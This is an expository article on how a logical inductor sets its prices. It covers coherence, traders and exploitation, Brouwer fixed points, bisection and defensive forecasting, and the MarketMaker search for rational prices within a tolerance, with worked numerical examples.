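# How a logical inductor computes its prices: fixed points, tolerances and the difficulty of approximate coherence

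## Prices, worlds and traders

A logical inductor is a computer program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day, while a second, slower program proves theorems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined the notion and gave an algorithm that meets the definition. The paper treats each probability as the price of a bet. A program counts as a logical inductor if no reasonably fast betting program can win unlimited money at its prices while risking only a limited amount. Finding such prices is a separate problem, because the bets depend on the prices, which must in turn depend on the bets.

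Such a program is needed because ordinary probability theory has a gap. Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably give a probability of 0.1 to the claim that it is a 7. But if the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, just as 1+1=2 does, and by the laws of probability a statement is never less probable than one that implies it. A reasoner who obeyed those laws would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. Any actual reasoner has worked out only some of the consequences of its axioms and still has to assign probabilities to the rest. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950.

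### Sentences, worlds and proofs

A *sentence* is a statement in a formal language, such as "1+1=2". A *prime sentence* is one that is not built from other sentences using "and", "or" or "not". For example, "(1+1=2) and not (2+2=5)" is built from two prime sentences, "1+1=2" and "2+2=5". A sentence of the form "there is an x such that ..." is also prime, however complex the part after "such that" is.

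A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence, and it can make both "1+1=2" and its negation true. A *consistent world* must respect the logical rules for "and", "or" and "not", and must make everything proved so far true. This standard is weaker than the name suggests. Until someone proves what the 87,653rd digit of π is, some consistent worlds make it a 7 and others make it an 8. A few make it both, if nobody has yet proved that a digit has only one value.

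The proofs come from a *deductive process*, a program that outputs a growing finite set of proved sentences, called D_n on day n. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. As D_n grows, the set of worlds consistent with it can only shrink. A computer can check whether a given assignment of true and false to a finite list of sentences agrees with D_n, but it cannot in general check whether the assignment agrees with everything the process will ever prove.

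### Prices and coherence

Each day the inductor writes down a *belief state*, a finite list of sentences with rational prices between 0 and 1. For instance, it might list "1+1=2" at 0.9 and Goldbach's conjecture at 0.98. Sentences missing from the list have price 0. A *share* of a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and the inductor buys and sells shares, or fractions of them, at its own prices. Whoever buys a share of "1+1=2" at 0.9 gains 0.1 in the worlds where the sentence is true and loses 0.9 in the others.

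Prices are *coherent* if they equal the average truth values of the sentences (true counting as 1, false as 0) under some probability distribution over consistent worlds. The logician Haim Gaifman first formalised the idea in 1964. Exactly one of a sentence φ and its negation is true in each consistent world, so if the worlds where φ is true have total probability p, the coherent prices of φ and its negation are p and 1 − p.

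Suppose instead that φ and its negation both cost 1/3. A trader can buy one share of each for 2/3. Whether φ is true or false, one share is worth 1 and the other nothing, so the trader makes 1/3 without risk. If both cost 2/3, the trader can make the same riskless profit by selling one share of each. Such a package of bets is traditionally called a Dutch book.

When prices are coherent, no trade makes a profit in every world. Each share costs exactly its average value over the distribution, so any trade has an average profit of zero, and a quantity that averages zero cannot be positive in every world. Bruno de Finetti showed that the converse also holds for finitely many sentences, so if prices are incoherent, some trade always has a sure profit.

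Prices that are coherent one day can be incoherent the next, even if they don't change. Suppose φ and ψ are prime sentences with no proved connection, priced at 0.6 and 0.5. These prices are coherent. Then the deductive process proves that φ implies ψ, which rules out the worlds where φ is true and ψ is false. A trader can now sell a share of φ and buy a share of ψ, taking in 0.1. In every remaining world, the share of ψ is worth at least as much as the share of φ that the trader owes.

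That example illustrates the main objection to using de Finetti's test as a standard for limited reasoners. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, take the objection from the philosopher Ellery Eells. A bookmaker can exploit a reasoner by knowing a single logical fact that the reasoner lacks, so a reasoner who is safe against every bookmaker must already know every logical fact. Requiring coherence only with what has been proved so far makes the demand finite, but meeting it may still take a lot of computation, since the number of truth assignments to check doubles with each new prime sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues instead weaken the test by restricting which bookmakers count.

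### Trading strategies

Their bookmakers are programs, and each day's output is a *trading strategy*: for each of finitely many sentences, a rule giving the number of shares bought (negative if sold) as a continuous function of the prices. The strategy also has a *cash term*, which records what the trade costs. If a strategy buys 3 shares of φ at 0.4 and sells 2 shares of ψ at 0.3, the cost is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, and the whole trade is

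−0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ.

Putting in 1 for true and 0 for false gives its value in each world: 0.4 if both sentences are true, 2.4 if only φ is, −2.6 if only ψ is, and −0.6 if neither is. The largest of these, 2.4, is the trade's *worst-case profit*, worst from the side of the inductor, which has to pay it. In general, with ξ_i for the number of shares of φ_i and p_i for its price, a trade has the form

ξ_1·(φ_1 − p_1) + ... + ξ_k·(φ_k − p_k),

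which is zero if one puts the prices in place of the truth values. So a trade makes money only to the extent that truth values differ from prices.

The numbers ξ_i may depend on today's prices as well as earlier ones. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a strategy that compares the prices of φ and its double negation, buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one. The number of shares it trades of each equals the price difference. If φ is priced at 0.4 and "not not φ" at 0.5, the strategy buys 0.1 shares of φ, sells 0.1 shares of "not not φ", and earns 0.01 in every consistent world.

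Trading strategies must be continuous because a discontinuous one can profit at any price the inductor sets. Suppose a trader buys one share of χ if its price is below 1/2 and otherwise sells one, where χ is the sentence "the price of χ today is below 1/2". Arithmetic can express this sentence because the inductor is a program. At a price of 0.49, χ is true and the trader gains 0.51 by buying, and at 0.5, χ is false and the trader gains 0.5 by selling. If the number of shares varies continuously with the price, then between a price at which the trader buys χ and a price at which it sells, there is one at which it does neither.

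Strategies need a notation so that a program can write them down. An *expressible feature* is a formula built from prices and rational constants using addition, multiplication, maximum and the reciprocal of max(1, x), which avoids division by zero. For example, max(0, price of φ on day 6 − price of ψ on day 7) equals 0.3 if the prices are 0.5 and 0.2. Subtraction, minimum and absolute value are easy to build from these operations. So are steep ramps, such as a feature that rises from 0 to 1 as a price goes from 0.50 to 0.51, which is a close substitute for the forbidden jump. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the exact list of operations is somewhat arbitrary, but they need the features to be continuous, short enough to write down quickly, and rich enough to pick out mistakes in the prices.

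### Exploitation and the criterion

A *trader* is a program that outputs one trading strategy for each day. For example, a simple trader buys a share of "1+1=2" every day, whatever the price.

On each day, a trader's combined trades to date have a value in every world that is consistent on that day. The trader *exploits* the prices if these values, taken over all days, have a floor but no ceiling. Suppose the inductor keeps "1+1=2" at 1/2 forever and the proof arrives on day 10. By day 9 the simple trader has spent 4.5, and its shares are still worthless in some consistent world, so the lowest value so far is −4.5. From day 10, its holdings have gained n/2 by day n in every consistent world. The values therefore have a floor of −4.5 and no ceiling, so the trader exploits these prices. If it had instead bought shares of a sentence that the process never proves or refutes, its holdings would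 have been worth n/2 in some worlds and −n/2 in others. Those values have no floor, so the trader would not have exploited the prices.

A trader can exploit prices even if no sentence it holds shares in is ever proved. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, and that φ is priced at 0.2 and ψ at 0.3. Ten shares of each cost 5 in total. Once the process has proved "φ or ψ", the twenty shares together are worth at least 10 in every consistent world. If the trader can repeat the purchase every day, its profit has no upper limit.

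A sequence of prices satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to the given deductive process. Such a sequence is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists for every deductive process. The criterion rules out only unlimited winnings, so an efficient trader may still win a finite amount, such as a thousand or a million, from a logical inductor.

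A trader is "efficiently computable" if the time it needs to write down its strategy for day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or 10n⁵. The bound depends on the day number itself, not the number of digits in it, so a trader with the bound n² has a million steps on day 1,000. Polynomial time is chosen for convenience. A stricter limit on traders would give an inductor that takes less computation to run but misses more patterns.

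### Three demands on prices

Three conditions on the prices are easy to confuse: the prices are coherent today, today's worst-case profit stays within a *tolerance*, and no efficient trader can exploit the prices over all time. Only the third defines a logical inductor, and small examples show that the three are distinct.

Coherent prices can still let the day's strategy earn more than the tolerance allows. Suppose φ and its negation each cost 1/2 on day 10, and the day's strategy buys one share of φ at any price. It makes a profit of 1/2 if φ is true. The tolerance in the 2016 algorithm is 2^-n on day n, or 1/1024 on day 10, so the price of φ would have to be at least 1023/1024.

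Incoherent prices can meet the tolerance. Suppose the day's strategy buys φ and its negation, each in proportion to 1/3 minus its price. If both prices are 1/3, the strategy trades nothing and earns nothing. The tolerance applies only to that strategy, and a different one could have made a sure profit of 1/3 by buying one share of each. The 2016 algorithm also applies its tolerance in all worlds, including inconsistent ones. In a world where φ and its negation are both true, buying one share of each at 1/3 earns 4/3. The algorithm takes logic into account elsewhere, when it caps each trader's losses.

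Prices can be coherent every day and still be exploitable. Let the price of φ be 0.4 on odd days and 0.6 on even days, and let the price of its negation be 0.6 on odd days and 0.4 on even days. Each day's prices are coherent as long as φ remains undecided. A trader that buys one share of φ on odd days and sells it on even days gains 0.2 every two days and never has more than 0.4 at stake.

A logical inductor's prices can be very bad on a finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two price sequences differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. One can therefore set every price on day 23 to zero and still have a logical inductor. Traders will get free shares that day, but only finitely many, so a trader whose profits were bounded will still have bounded profits.

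If a single trader's worst-case profit stays within a tolerance of 2^-n on every day n, its total winnings stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, so that trader does not exploit the prices. The 2016 algorithm relies on this after merging all efficient traders into one.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for each sentence converges, and that the limiting prices are coherent, meaning that each is an average over worlds consistent with everything the process ever proves. Coherence in the limit alone would still allow prices of 1 for both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" until the day the program finishes. Logical inductors also satisfy a somewhat stronger condition. If an efficient program lists sentences φ_1, φ_2, and so on, then the sum of the day-n prices of φ_n and its negation tends to 1. However, for theories strong enough to describe computations,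 no computable function bounds the time by which a provable sentence must have a price near 1, because such a function would yield a method for deciding which sentences are provable.

### Brouwer's theorem

The 2016 algorithm relies on a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer to set prices that meet a tolerance. The prices of k sentences are k numbers between 0 and 1, so together they form a point in a k-dimensional cube. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from such a cube to itself has a *fixed point*, a point that the map sends to itself. The same holds for any other bounded convex shape in finitely many dimensions that includes its boundary.

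For a single sentence, a graph shows why the theorem holds. The graph of a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the output equals the input. The theorem can fail if any of its conditions is dropped. The map that sends every number below 1/2 to 1 and all others to 0 has no fixed point, because it jumps over the diagonal, much as the strategy for χ jumped from buying to selling. A quarter turn of a circle is continuous but moves every point, which is possible because a circle without its inside is not convex. Moving each number halfway towards 1 fixes only the number 1, so the map has no fixed point if the interval leaves out that endpoint. The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not provide a procedure for finding it.

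## One sentence, one trader: a price found by bisection

With one sentence and one trader, a program can find a price by checking signs and repeatedly halving an interval. Let S(p) be the number of shares of a sentence φ that the trader buys at price p (negative if it sells), and let S be continuous. The trader's profit is (1 − p)·S(p) if φ is true and −p·S(p) if φ is false. The most it can make is therefore (1 − p)·S(p) when it buys and p·|S(p)| when it sells. This maximum is zero if the trader buys at a price of 1, sells at a price of 0, or doesn't trade.

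### Halving the interval

If S(0) ≤ 0, a price of 0 works, because the trader gets nothing for any shares it sells. If S(1) ≥ 0, a price of 1 works, because the trader pays the most that each share could be worth. Otherwise the trader buys at 0 and sells at 1, and since S is continuous, the trader neither buys nor sells at some price in between.

Bisection closes in on such a price. The program tries the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 1. If the trader buys there, the price is too low and the program keeps the upper half. If the trader sells, the program keeps the lower half. It then repeats the step on the remaining interval. It may never hit the exact price, which can be irrational. For example, a trader that buys 1/2 − p² shares at price p stops trading only at 1/√2. The program therefore stops once the trader's profit is at most a tolerance ε in every outcome.

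The number of halvings needed depends on how steep S is. Suppose its slope is at most L, so that moving the price by d changes the number of shares by at most L·d. After k halvings, the interval has width 2^-k and still contains a price at which S is zero, so the trader buys or sells at most L/2^k shares at any price in it. No share can earn more than 1, so the worst-case profit is also at most L/2^k. To keep that profit within a tolerance ε, log₂(L/ε) halvings, rounded up, are enough. With a tolerance of 1/1024, that is 17 halvings for a slope of 100 and 30 for a slope of a million.

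Take S(p) = 0.6 − p as an example. This trader buys below 0.6 and sells above it, and its profit is (1 − p)(0.6 − p) if φ is true and p(p − 0.6) if φ is false. The first three midpoints give:

| Price | Shares bought | Profit if φ is true | Profit if φ is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.75 | −0.15 | −0.0375 | 0.1125 |
| 0.625 | −0.025 | −0.0094 | 0.0156 |

With a tolerance of 1/32, or about 0.031, the program rejects 0.5 and 0.75 and accepts 0.625. The formula allows for five halvings here, but the search ends sooner.

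Setting each profit equal to 1/32 and solving for p gives the range of acceptable prices, from about 0.533 to 0.648. With a tolerance of 1/2, the range runs from about 0.065 to 1. At a price of 1, the trader sells 0.4 of a share and gains at most 0.4, which is below 1/2. The 2016 algorithm uses a tolerance of 1/32 on day 5 and 1/2 on day 1, so on the first day it could give φ almost any price against this trader.

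The procedure doesn't depend on whether φ is true or has been proved. Against a trader that always sells "1+1=2", the program sets a price of 0. The trader then gives away shares worth 1 each, so it doesn't profit, but 0 is a terrible probability for "1+1=2". The price improves only if another trader would buy at 0. There can also be several acceptable prices that are far apart. Against a trader whose S is zero at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, all three prices are equally safe, and bisection returns 0.5 only because it tries that price first.

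### Defensive forecasting

The same argument appeared in the theory of forecasting a decade before logical induction. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe a game with three players: Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality. Skeptic starts with a capital of 1. In each round:

1. Reality may reveal some background information.
2. Skeptic announces a continuous function S that gives the number of shares it will buy at each possible price.
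3. Forecaster announces a price p between 0 and 1.
4. Reality announces the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Skeptic's capital then changes by S(p)·(y − p). The theorem states that Forecaster can play so that this capital never grows, whatever the other two do. If S is zero at some price, Forecaster picks that price, and the capital stays the same. If S is positive everywhere, Forecaster picks 1, so y − p is zero or negative and Skeptic cannot gain. If S is negative everywhere, Forecaster picks 0, and again Skeptic cannot gain. When Forecaster uses bisection to approximate the zero, the capital can grow by up to ε in a round, which is harmless if the tolerances have a finite sum.

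Reality moves last, after seeing the price, and the theorem assumes nothing about how it chooses the outcome. Outcomes may be random, fixed in advance, or chosen to work against Forecaster. The result therefore suits logic, where a sentence can refer to its own price. The bound on Skeptic's profit holds for both outcomes, so it also doesn't matter if a sentence stays undecided for years.

Vovk and his coauthors treat Skeptic's capital as a measure of how badly the forecasts disagree with the outcomes. If the outcomes follow the forecast probabilities, and Skeptic never risks more than it has, the chance that its capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1/100. So if Skeptic gets rich, that is good evidence against the forecasts. Conversely, they cite a theorem of Jean Ville that for any event that is very improbable under the forecasts, there is a strategy that makes Skeptic rich if the event happens.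 A forecaster who can defeat a given Skeptic therefore passes the corresponding statistical test on every possible sequence of outcomes.

*Predictions as statements and decisions* (Vovk, 2006) traces the idea to Leonid Levin, who proved in 1976 that for any test of randomness there is a probability distribution that the test does not reject, whatever the outcome. Levin's ideal forecasts are not computable, but a computable strategy for Skeptic in the game leads to computable forecasts.

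Some tests, however, are very easy to pass. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) works through a test that only compares the average forecast with the average outcome. Defensive forecasting passes it by always predicting that the last outcome will repeat. After T rounds the two averages differ by at most 1/T, although every forecast is 0 or 1 and many may be wrong. The test allows this because Skeptic's bet doesn't depend on the price, so Forecaster has no reason to choose anything between 0 and 1.

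Better forecasts require a Skeptic whose bets do depend on the price. One such Skeptic looks at past rounds in which the forecast was close to p. If the event happened more often in those rounds than the forecasts implied, S(p) is positive; otherwise it is negative. Vovk and colleagues tried this on 1,000 random bits, using ten halvings per forecast. The forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which essentially predicts the frequency of ones so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. When the ones began, the forecasts rose again but stayed around 0.5 for a while before rising further.

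Perdomo and Recht present the price search as a general subroutine that tries 1, then 0, then bisects. By their count it takes log(1/ε) evaluations of S, which agrees with the count above for a slope of 1. In *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, Noarov and Roth (2026) use the same rule in machine learning. Their Skeptic combines tests for patterns in the forecaster's past errors, and they set each forecast where the combined gain changes sign. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the method matched or beat the better of two older families of methods. The older methods each maintained 100 simple predictors instead of one and took 20 to 66 times as long per round.

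### Why the strategy comes before the price

Forecaster's defence works only because Skeptic moves first. If Skeptic could see the price before deciding whether to buy or sell, Forecaster would have to guess which it would do. A price of 1 prevents a buyer from profiting and a price of 0 prevents a seller from profiting, but no price prevents both. At a price of p, a buyer gains 1 − p per share if the event happens and a seller gains p if it doesn't, so one of them could always gain at least 1/2 per share.

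Skeptic only has to announce one function per round, not its plan for the whole game, and that function may depend on everything that has happened so far. A logical inductor gets the same information by running the trader, which outputs a formula for the day. The inductor can evaluate this formula at any number of candidate prices before choosing one.

### Why the strategy must be continuous

An early announcement does not help if S can jump. Consider again the sentence χ, "the price of χ today is below 0.5", and the trader that buys one share below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. At a price p below 0.5, the trader's largest possible profit is 1 − p, which is more than 1/2. At 0.5 or above, it is p, which is at least 1/2. This profit is therefore smallest at a price of exactly 0.5, where it is 1/2. The 2016 algorithm would accept that price on day 1, when the tolerance is 1/2. On any later day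 the tolerance is smaller, so no price would be acceptable and bisection would halve the interval around 0.5 forever.

The jump alone rules out a good price, whatever sentence the trader bets on. This trader might well lose on an ordinary sentence, but the self-reference in χ ensures that the worst case actually happens.

The statistician Philip Dawid used the same construction in 1985 to argue that no forecasting method can be reliable on every sequence. In Dawid's sequence, the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. A gambler can exploit this by buying one share per unit of capital when the forecast is below 0.5 and selling one per unit otherwise. This multiplies the gambler's capital by at least 1.5 every round, and so by more than 57 in ten rounds, without risking bankruptcy.

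A steep ramp can replace the jump. The trader buys one share at prices up to 0.48, sells one share from 0.50 upwards, and changes steadily from buying to selling in between, so it trades nothing at 0.49. The ramp's slope is 100, so on day 10 the program needs at most 17 halvings to find an acceptable price. Buying a share of χ at that price would still make a profit, but this trader doesn't buy any.

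Vovk and colleagues answer Dawid in the same way. On Dawid's sequence, the forecasts of a suitably thorough defensive forecaster approach 0.5. They are still wrong in the sense that the event happens whenever the forecast is slightly below 0.5, but no continuous test can detect this, and neither can an observer who reads the forecasts with only finite precision. Vovk and colleagues also conjecture that every natural law of classical probability corresponds to a continuous strategy, in which case restricting attention to continuous tests would lose little. The restriction does exclude some tests that are easy to state, such as sorting forecasts into those below 0.5 and the rest, then checking each group separately. To pass those, a forecaster has to randomise, for instance by drawing the price from two very close values on either side of the jump, as in *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024).

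### Sentences about their own price

The trader with the ramp did not trade at a price of 0.49, but a trader with a steeper ramp could profit there. A logical inductor has to withstand every efficient trader, including those whose ramps get steeper each day. This forces the price towards the threshold.

For each day n, let χ_n be the sentence "the price of χ_n on day n is below 0.8". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of χ_n converges to 0.8 as n grows. Their paradox resistance theorem gives the same result for any rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

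To see why, suppose the price were below 0.75 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share of χ_n when the price is at most 0.8 − 1/n, nothing when it is 0.8 or above, and an amount that falls linearly from one share to zero in between. This strategy is continuous, with a slope of n on day n. The trader buys only when the price is below 0.8, which is exactly when χ_n is true, so every share it buys is provably worth 1. On infinitely many days it would therefore get a share worth 1 for less than 0.75. If the price were above 0.85 on infinitely many days, a mirror-image trader could keep selling shares that are provably worth 0 for more than 0.85.

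A share bought on day n may not pay out until much later. Until the deductive process proves χ_n, some consistent worlds still make it false, so a trader that bought a share every day could run up unlimited possible losses unless it limited how many unsettled shares it held. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid handling this separately by using their more general theorem that if an efficient program lists combinations of shares that are provably worth 0, the inductor's prices for those combinations tend to 0. Here the combination is the number of shares bought times the difference between 1 and χ_n. It is provably worth 0 every day, yet its price would be above 0.25 infinitely often, which contradicts the theorem.

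The theorem does not determine whether the price on a given day is above or below 0.8. The price must be so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can reliably tell which. Traders would buy if χ_n looked more than 80% likely to be true, and sell if it looked less likely. So the proportion of true sentences among χ_1, ..., χ_n comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 again and again as n grows.

Only the price of χ_n on day n behaves like this. Once day n is over, that price is a fixed number, and anyone with enough computing power can compute it and check whether it was below 0.8. After the deductive process proves or refutes χ_n, the sentence's price approaches 1 or 0, like that of any other settled sentence.

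## Several sentences, one trader: the fixed point and its rational approximation

With several sentences, a program can no longer find prices by bisecting one price at a time, because the number of shares a trader buys of one sentence may depend on the price of another. Let p be the price of φ and q the price of ψ, and take a trader that buys q − 1/2 shares of φ and 1/2 − p shares of ψ. Suppose a program starts with q at 0.6 and looks for a safe p. The trader buys 0.1 shares of φ whatever p is, so the program has to set p to 1. The trader then sells half a share of ψ, so q has to drop to 0. Next it sells half a share of φ, so p drops to 0, and then it buys half a share of ψ, so q rises to 1. The trader now buys φ again, and p returns to 1. The program cycles through the four corners of the unit square forever, although the trader would not trade at all if both prices were 1/2.

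MarketMaker, the price-setting subroutine of the 2016 algorithm, sets all the day's prices together. It takes the day number n, the day's trading strategy and the prices of all earlier days, and returns a belief state at which the strategy earns at most 2^-n in any world. The strategy may come from any trader, including the one that merges all efficient traders. Garrabrant and colleagues first prove that there are prices at which the strategy makes no profit, and then that a search can find rational prices that meet the 2^-n bound.

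### The price-adjustment map

Write V for a list of candidate prices, V(φ) for the price of φ in that list, and T(V)[φ] for the number of shares of φ that the strategy buys at those prices. The proof uses a map that replaces each price V(φ) by

max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(V)[φ])).

The map adds the number of shares to the price and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If φ costs 0.5 and the trader buys 0.1 shares, the new price is 0.6. If the trader buys 3 shares, the new price is 1, and if it sells 0.7 shares, the new price is 0.

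Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding a price to a number of shares is odd. In *Logical inductor construction*, a set of reader's notes, IssaRice gives a way to arrive at the formula. Suppose the market maker can repeatedly name a price, see what the trader would do, and take the price back. If the trader would buy, the price should go up. With steps of a fixed size, this can loop. If each step is 0.1, for example, a trader that stops buying at 0.55 sends the price from 0.5 to 0.6 and back to 0.5. If the size of each step is instead the number of shares, the steps shrink as the trader trades fewer shares. A rule that jumps straight to a price of 1 whenever the trader buys and 0 whenever it sells is discontinuous, and it has no fixed point for the trader S(p) = 0.6 − p, which buys at 0 and sells at 1.

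Even with the better step size, applying the map repeatedly may not converge. An example is the earlier strategy that buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the other, each in an amount equal to the price difference. For this strategy the map swaps the two prices, so 0.4 and 0.5 become 0.5 and 0.4, and the next application swaps them back. The fixed points are all the pairs in which the two prices are equal.

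### Why a fixed point exists

A trading strategy involves only finitely many sentences, say k of them. MarketMaker gives every other sentence a price of 0 that day, and the prices from earlier days are already known. The map therefore sends the k-dimensional cube of prices between 0 and 1 to itself.

The map is also continuous. Each T(V)[φ] is an expressible feature, and addition, multiplication, maximum and the reciprocal of max(1, x) all produce continuous functions from continuous ones. Adding V(φ) and cutting off the result at 0 and 1 also preserves continuity. By Brouwer's theorem, some list of prices is therefore a fixed point. Garrabrant and colleagues say this step is why they required strategies to be continuous.

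### Why the trader cannot profit there

Let V be a fixed point, and suppose the trader buys some φ at these prices. Then V(φ) + T(V)[φ] is larger than V(φ), but the map returns V(φ), so the cut-off must have lowered the sum. The cut-off only lowers numbers to 1, so V(φ) is 1. By the same reasoning, if the trader sells some φ, then V(φ) is 0.

At a fixed point, the trader buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0. A share is always worth between 0 and 1, so neither kind of trade can make money. This holds for every sentence in every world, so the trades can't make money in total either. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result the Fixed Point Lemma: for any strategy and any earlier prices, there are prices for today at which the strategy makes no profit in any world.

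For the trader that made the program cycle through the corners of the square, the only fixed point is p = q = 1/2. If p were 1, the trader would sell ψ, forcing q to 0, but then it would also sell φ, forcing p to 0 and contradicting p = 1. The other three edges contain no fixed point for similar reasons.

### Profit, sentence by sentence

A strategy's profit in a world W is the sum of T(V)[φ]·(W(φ) − V(φ)) over the sentences φ it trades, where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 otherwise. MarketMaker considers every combination of truth values, including inconsistent ones, so choosing the more profitable truth value for each sentence separately gives the trader's most profitable world. As with a single sentence, each share it buys earns at most 1 − V(φ), and each share it sells earns at most V(φ).

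Let T⁺ be the number of shares of a sentence that the trader buys, or 0 if it sells, and let T⁻ be the number it sells, or 0 if it buys. The worst-case profit is then the sum over all traded sentences of

T⁺·(1 − V) + T⁻·V.

Going through all four combinations of truth values gave a worst-case profit of 2.4 for the trade −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ at prices of 0.4 and 0.3. The formula gives the same result, 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.4. For a strategy with 20 sentences, the formula has 20 terms, while there are 1,048,576 combinations. The proof by Garrabrant and colleagues goes through the combinations, which is enough to show that the check is computable, but a program can use the formula instead.

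No term in the sum can be negative, so the total is zero only if every term is zero, which means that the trader buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0. Prices with that property are fixed points of the map, so the fixed points are exactly the prices at which the worst-case profit is zero. This also resolves IssaRice's question of whether a different rate of adjustment would change the fixed points. It would not, because they depend only on whether the trader buys or sells. Adding twice or half as many shares changes only how far the map moves a price.

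The formula would fail if only consistent worlds counted. Suppose a trader buys one share of φ and one share of its negation, regardless of price. If each costs 1/2, the trader pays 1 and gets back 1 in every consistent world. But the formula gives a worst-case profit of 1, which the trader would make in an inconsistent world where both sentences are true. MarketMaker therefore rejects these sensible prices. It accepts only prices that add up to almost 2, at which the trader loses almost 1 in every consistent world. Those prices are absurd as probabilities, and a trader that sold both sentences could make a riskless profit from them. Prices move back towards a total of 1 only when the merged strategy includes such sellers.

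The advantage of this crudeness is that MarketMaker doesn't take the deductive process, the record of what has been proved, as an input. Its guarantee against the trader holds for all deductive processes at once.

### A price that no belief state can hold

The fixed point may be irrational, but a belief state holds only rational prices. For example, the trader from the previous section that buys S(p) = 1/2 − p² shares of a single sentence stops trading only at p = 1/√2, about 0.7071. It buys at 0 and sells at 1, so neither 0 nor 1 is a fixed point, and 1/√2 is the only price at which its worst-case profit is exactly zero.

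On day 10 the tolerance is 2^-10 = 1/1024, or about 0.00098, and MarketMaker only needs a fraction close enough to 1/√2. These three are candidates:

| Price p | p² | Shares bought | Worst-case profit | At most 1/1024? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/7 | 25/49 | −1/98 | 5/7 × 1/98 ≈ 0.0073 | no |
| 7/10 | 49/100 | 1/100 | 3/10 × 1/100 = 0.003 | no |
| 12/17 | 144/289 | 1/578 | 5/17 × 1/578 ≈ 0.0005 | yes |

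The last row works because 2 × 144 is 288, one less than 289, so (12/17)² is only 1/578 below 1/2. All prices from about 0.7048 to 0.7081 pass, and 12/17 has the smallest denominator of any fraction in that range.

Irrational fixed points come from multiplying prices together or dividing by them. If a strategy uses only addition, maximum and multiplication by constants, the conditions for a fixed point reduce to finitely many systems of linear equations and inequalities with rational coefficients. At least one of these systems has a solution, and any solvable system of this kind has a rational solution.

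This difficulty is common in the theory of equilibria. Yannakakis (2008) points out in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* that a computer cannot write out an irrational solution, so one has to specify what information about it to compute, and some choices may be harder than others. For exact solutions, *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) describes a class called FIXP, due to Etessami and Yannakakis, whose problems involve finding a fixed point of a map built from rational constants by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, minimum and maximum. The price-adjustment map is built this way, so finding its exact fixed points is a problem in FIXP. MarketMaker's task is easier because it only has to keep the trader's profit small.

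### The search for rational prices

Rational prices that meet the tolerance always exist. At a fixed point, the worst-case profit is zero. The worst-case profit is a continuous function of the prices, because it is a sum of finitely many continuous terms, so it stays below 2^-n in some small region of the cube around the fixed point. Any such region contains points whose coordinates are all rational, even when the fixed point lies on the boundary of the cube. Each of these points is a belief state that meets the tolerance. The size of the region depends on how steeply the strategy reacts to prices, but the proof works for any size.

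MarketMaker finds such a belief state by trying them all:

1. Go through the belief states in some fixed order that eventually reaches every one. This is possible because each is a finite list of sentences and fractions.
2. Skip any belief state that gives a price above 0 to a sentence outside the strategy.
3. Compute the strategy's trades at the listed prices, and from them the worst-case profit.
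4. Stop at the first belief state where this profit is at most 2^-n.

In step 3, the program can compute the profit and compare it with 2^-n exactly, because each operation allowed in an expressible feature turns rational inputs into a rational output. If features could produce arbitrary real numbers, a program that computed them to more and more digits might never determine whether the profit exceeded 2^-n.

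These steps don't use the price-adjustment map. The map and Brouwer's theorem are used only to prove that the search ends. For the trader S(p) = 1/2 − p² on day 10, a program that tries fractions in order of their denominators, starting with 0 and 1, stops at 12/17 on its 93rd attempt. Bisection would stop at 181/256 on its eighth attempt. Both prices meet the tolerance, so the day's prices depend on the order of the search as well as on the strategy. Garrabrant and colleagues leave that order open, which is why they describe their algorithm's running time as underspecified.

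### Accepted prices far from any fixed point

The existence proof looks for rational prices near a fixed point, but the search may stop somewhere else entirely. Consider a trader that buys

S(p) = ((p − 0.2)² + 0.001)·(0.9 − p)

shares of one sentence. The first factor is always positive, so the only fixed point is 0.9. Near 0.2, however, the first factor gets very small. At a price of exactly 0.2 the trader buys 0.0007 shares and can earn at most 0.8 × 0.0007 = 0.00056, which is within the tolerance of 0.00098 on day 10. MarketMaker could therefore price the sentence at 0.2 that day. It could not choose 0.5, where the trader can earn about 0.018. If the trader uses the same formula on day 11, the tolerance is about 0.00049, every price near 0.2 fails, and only prices around 0.9 are left.

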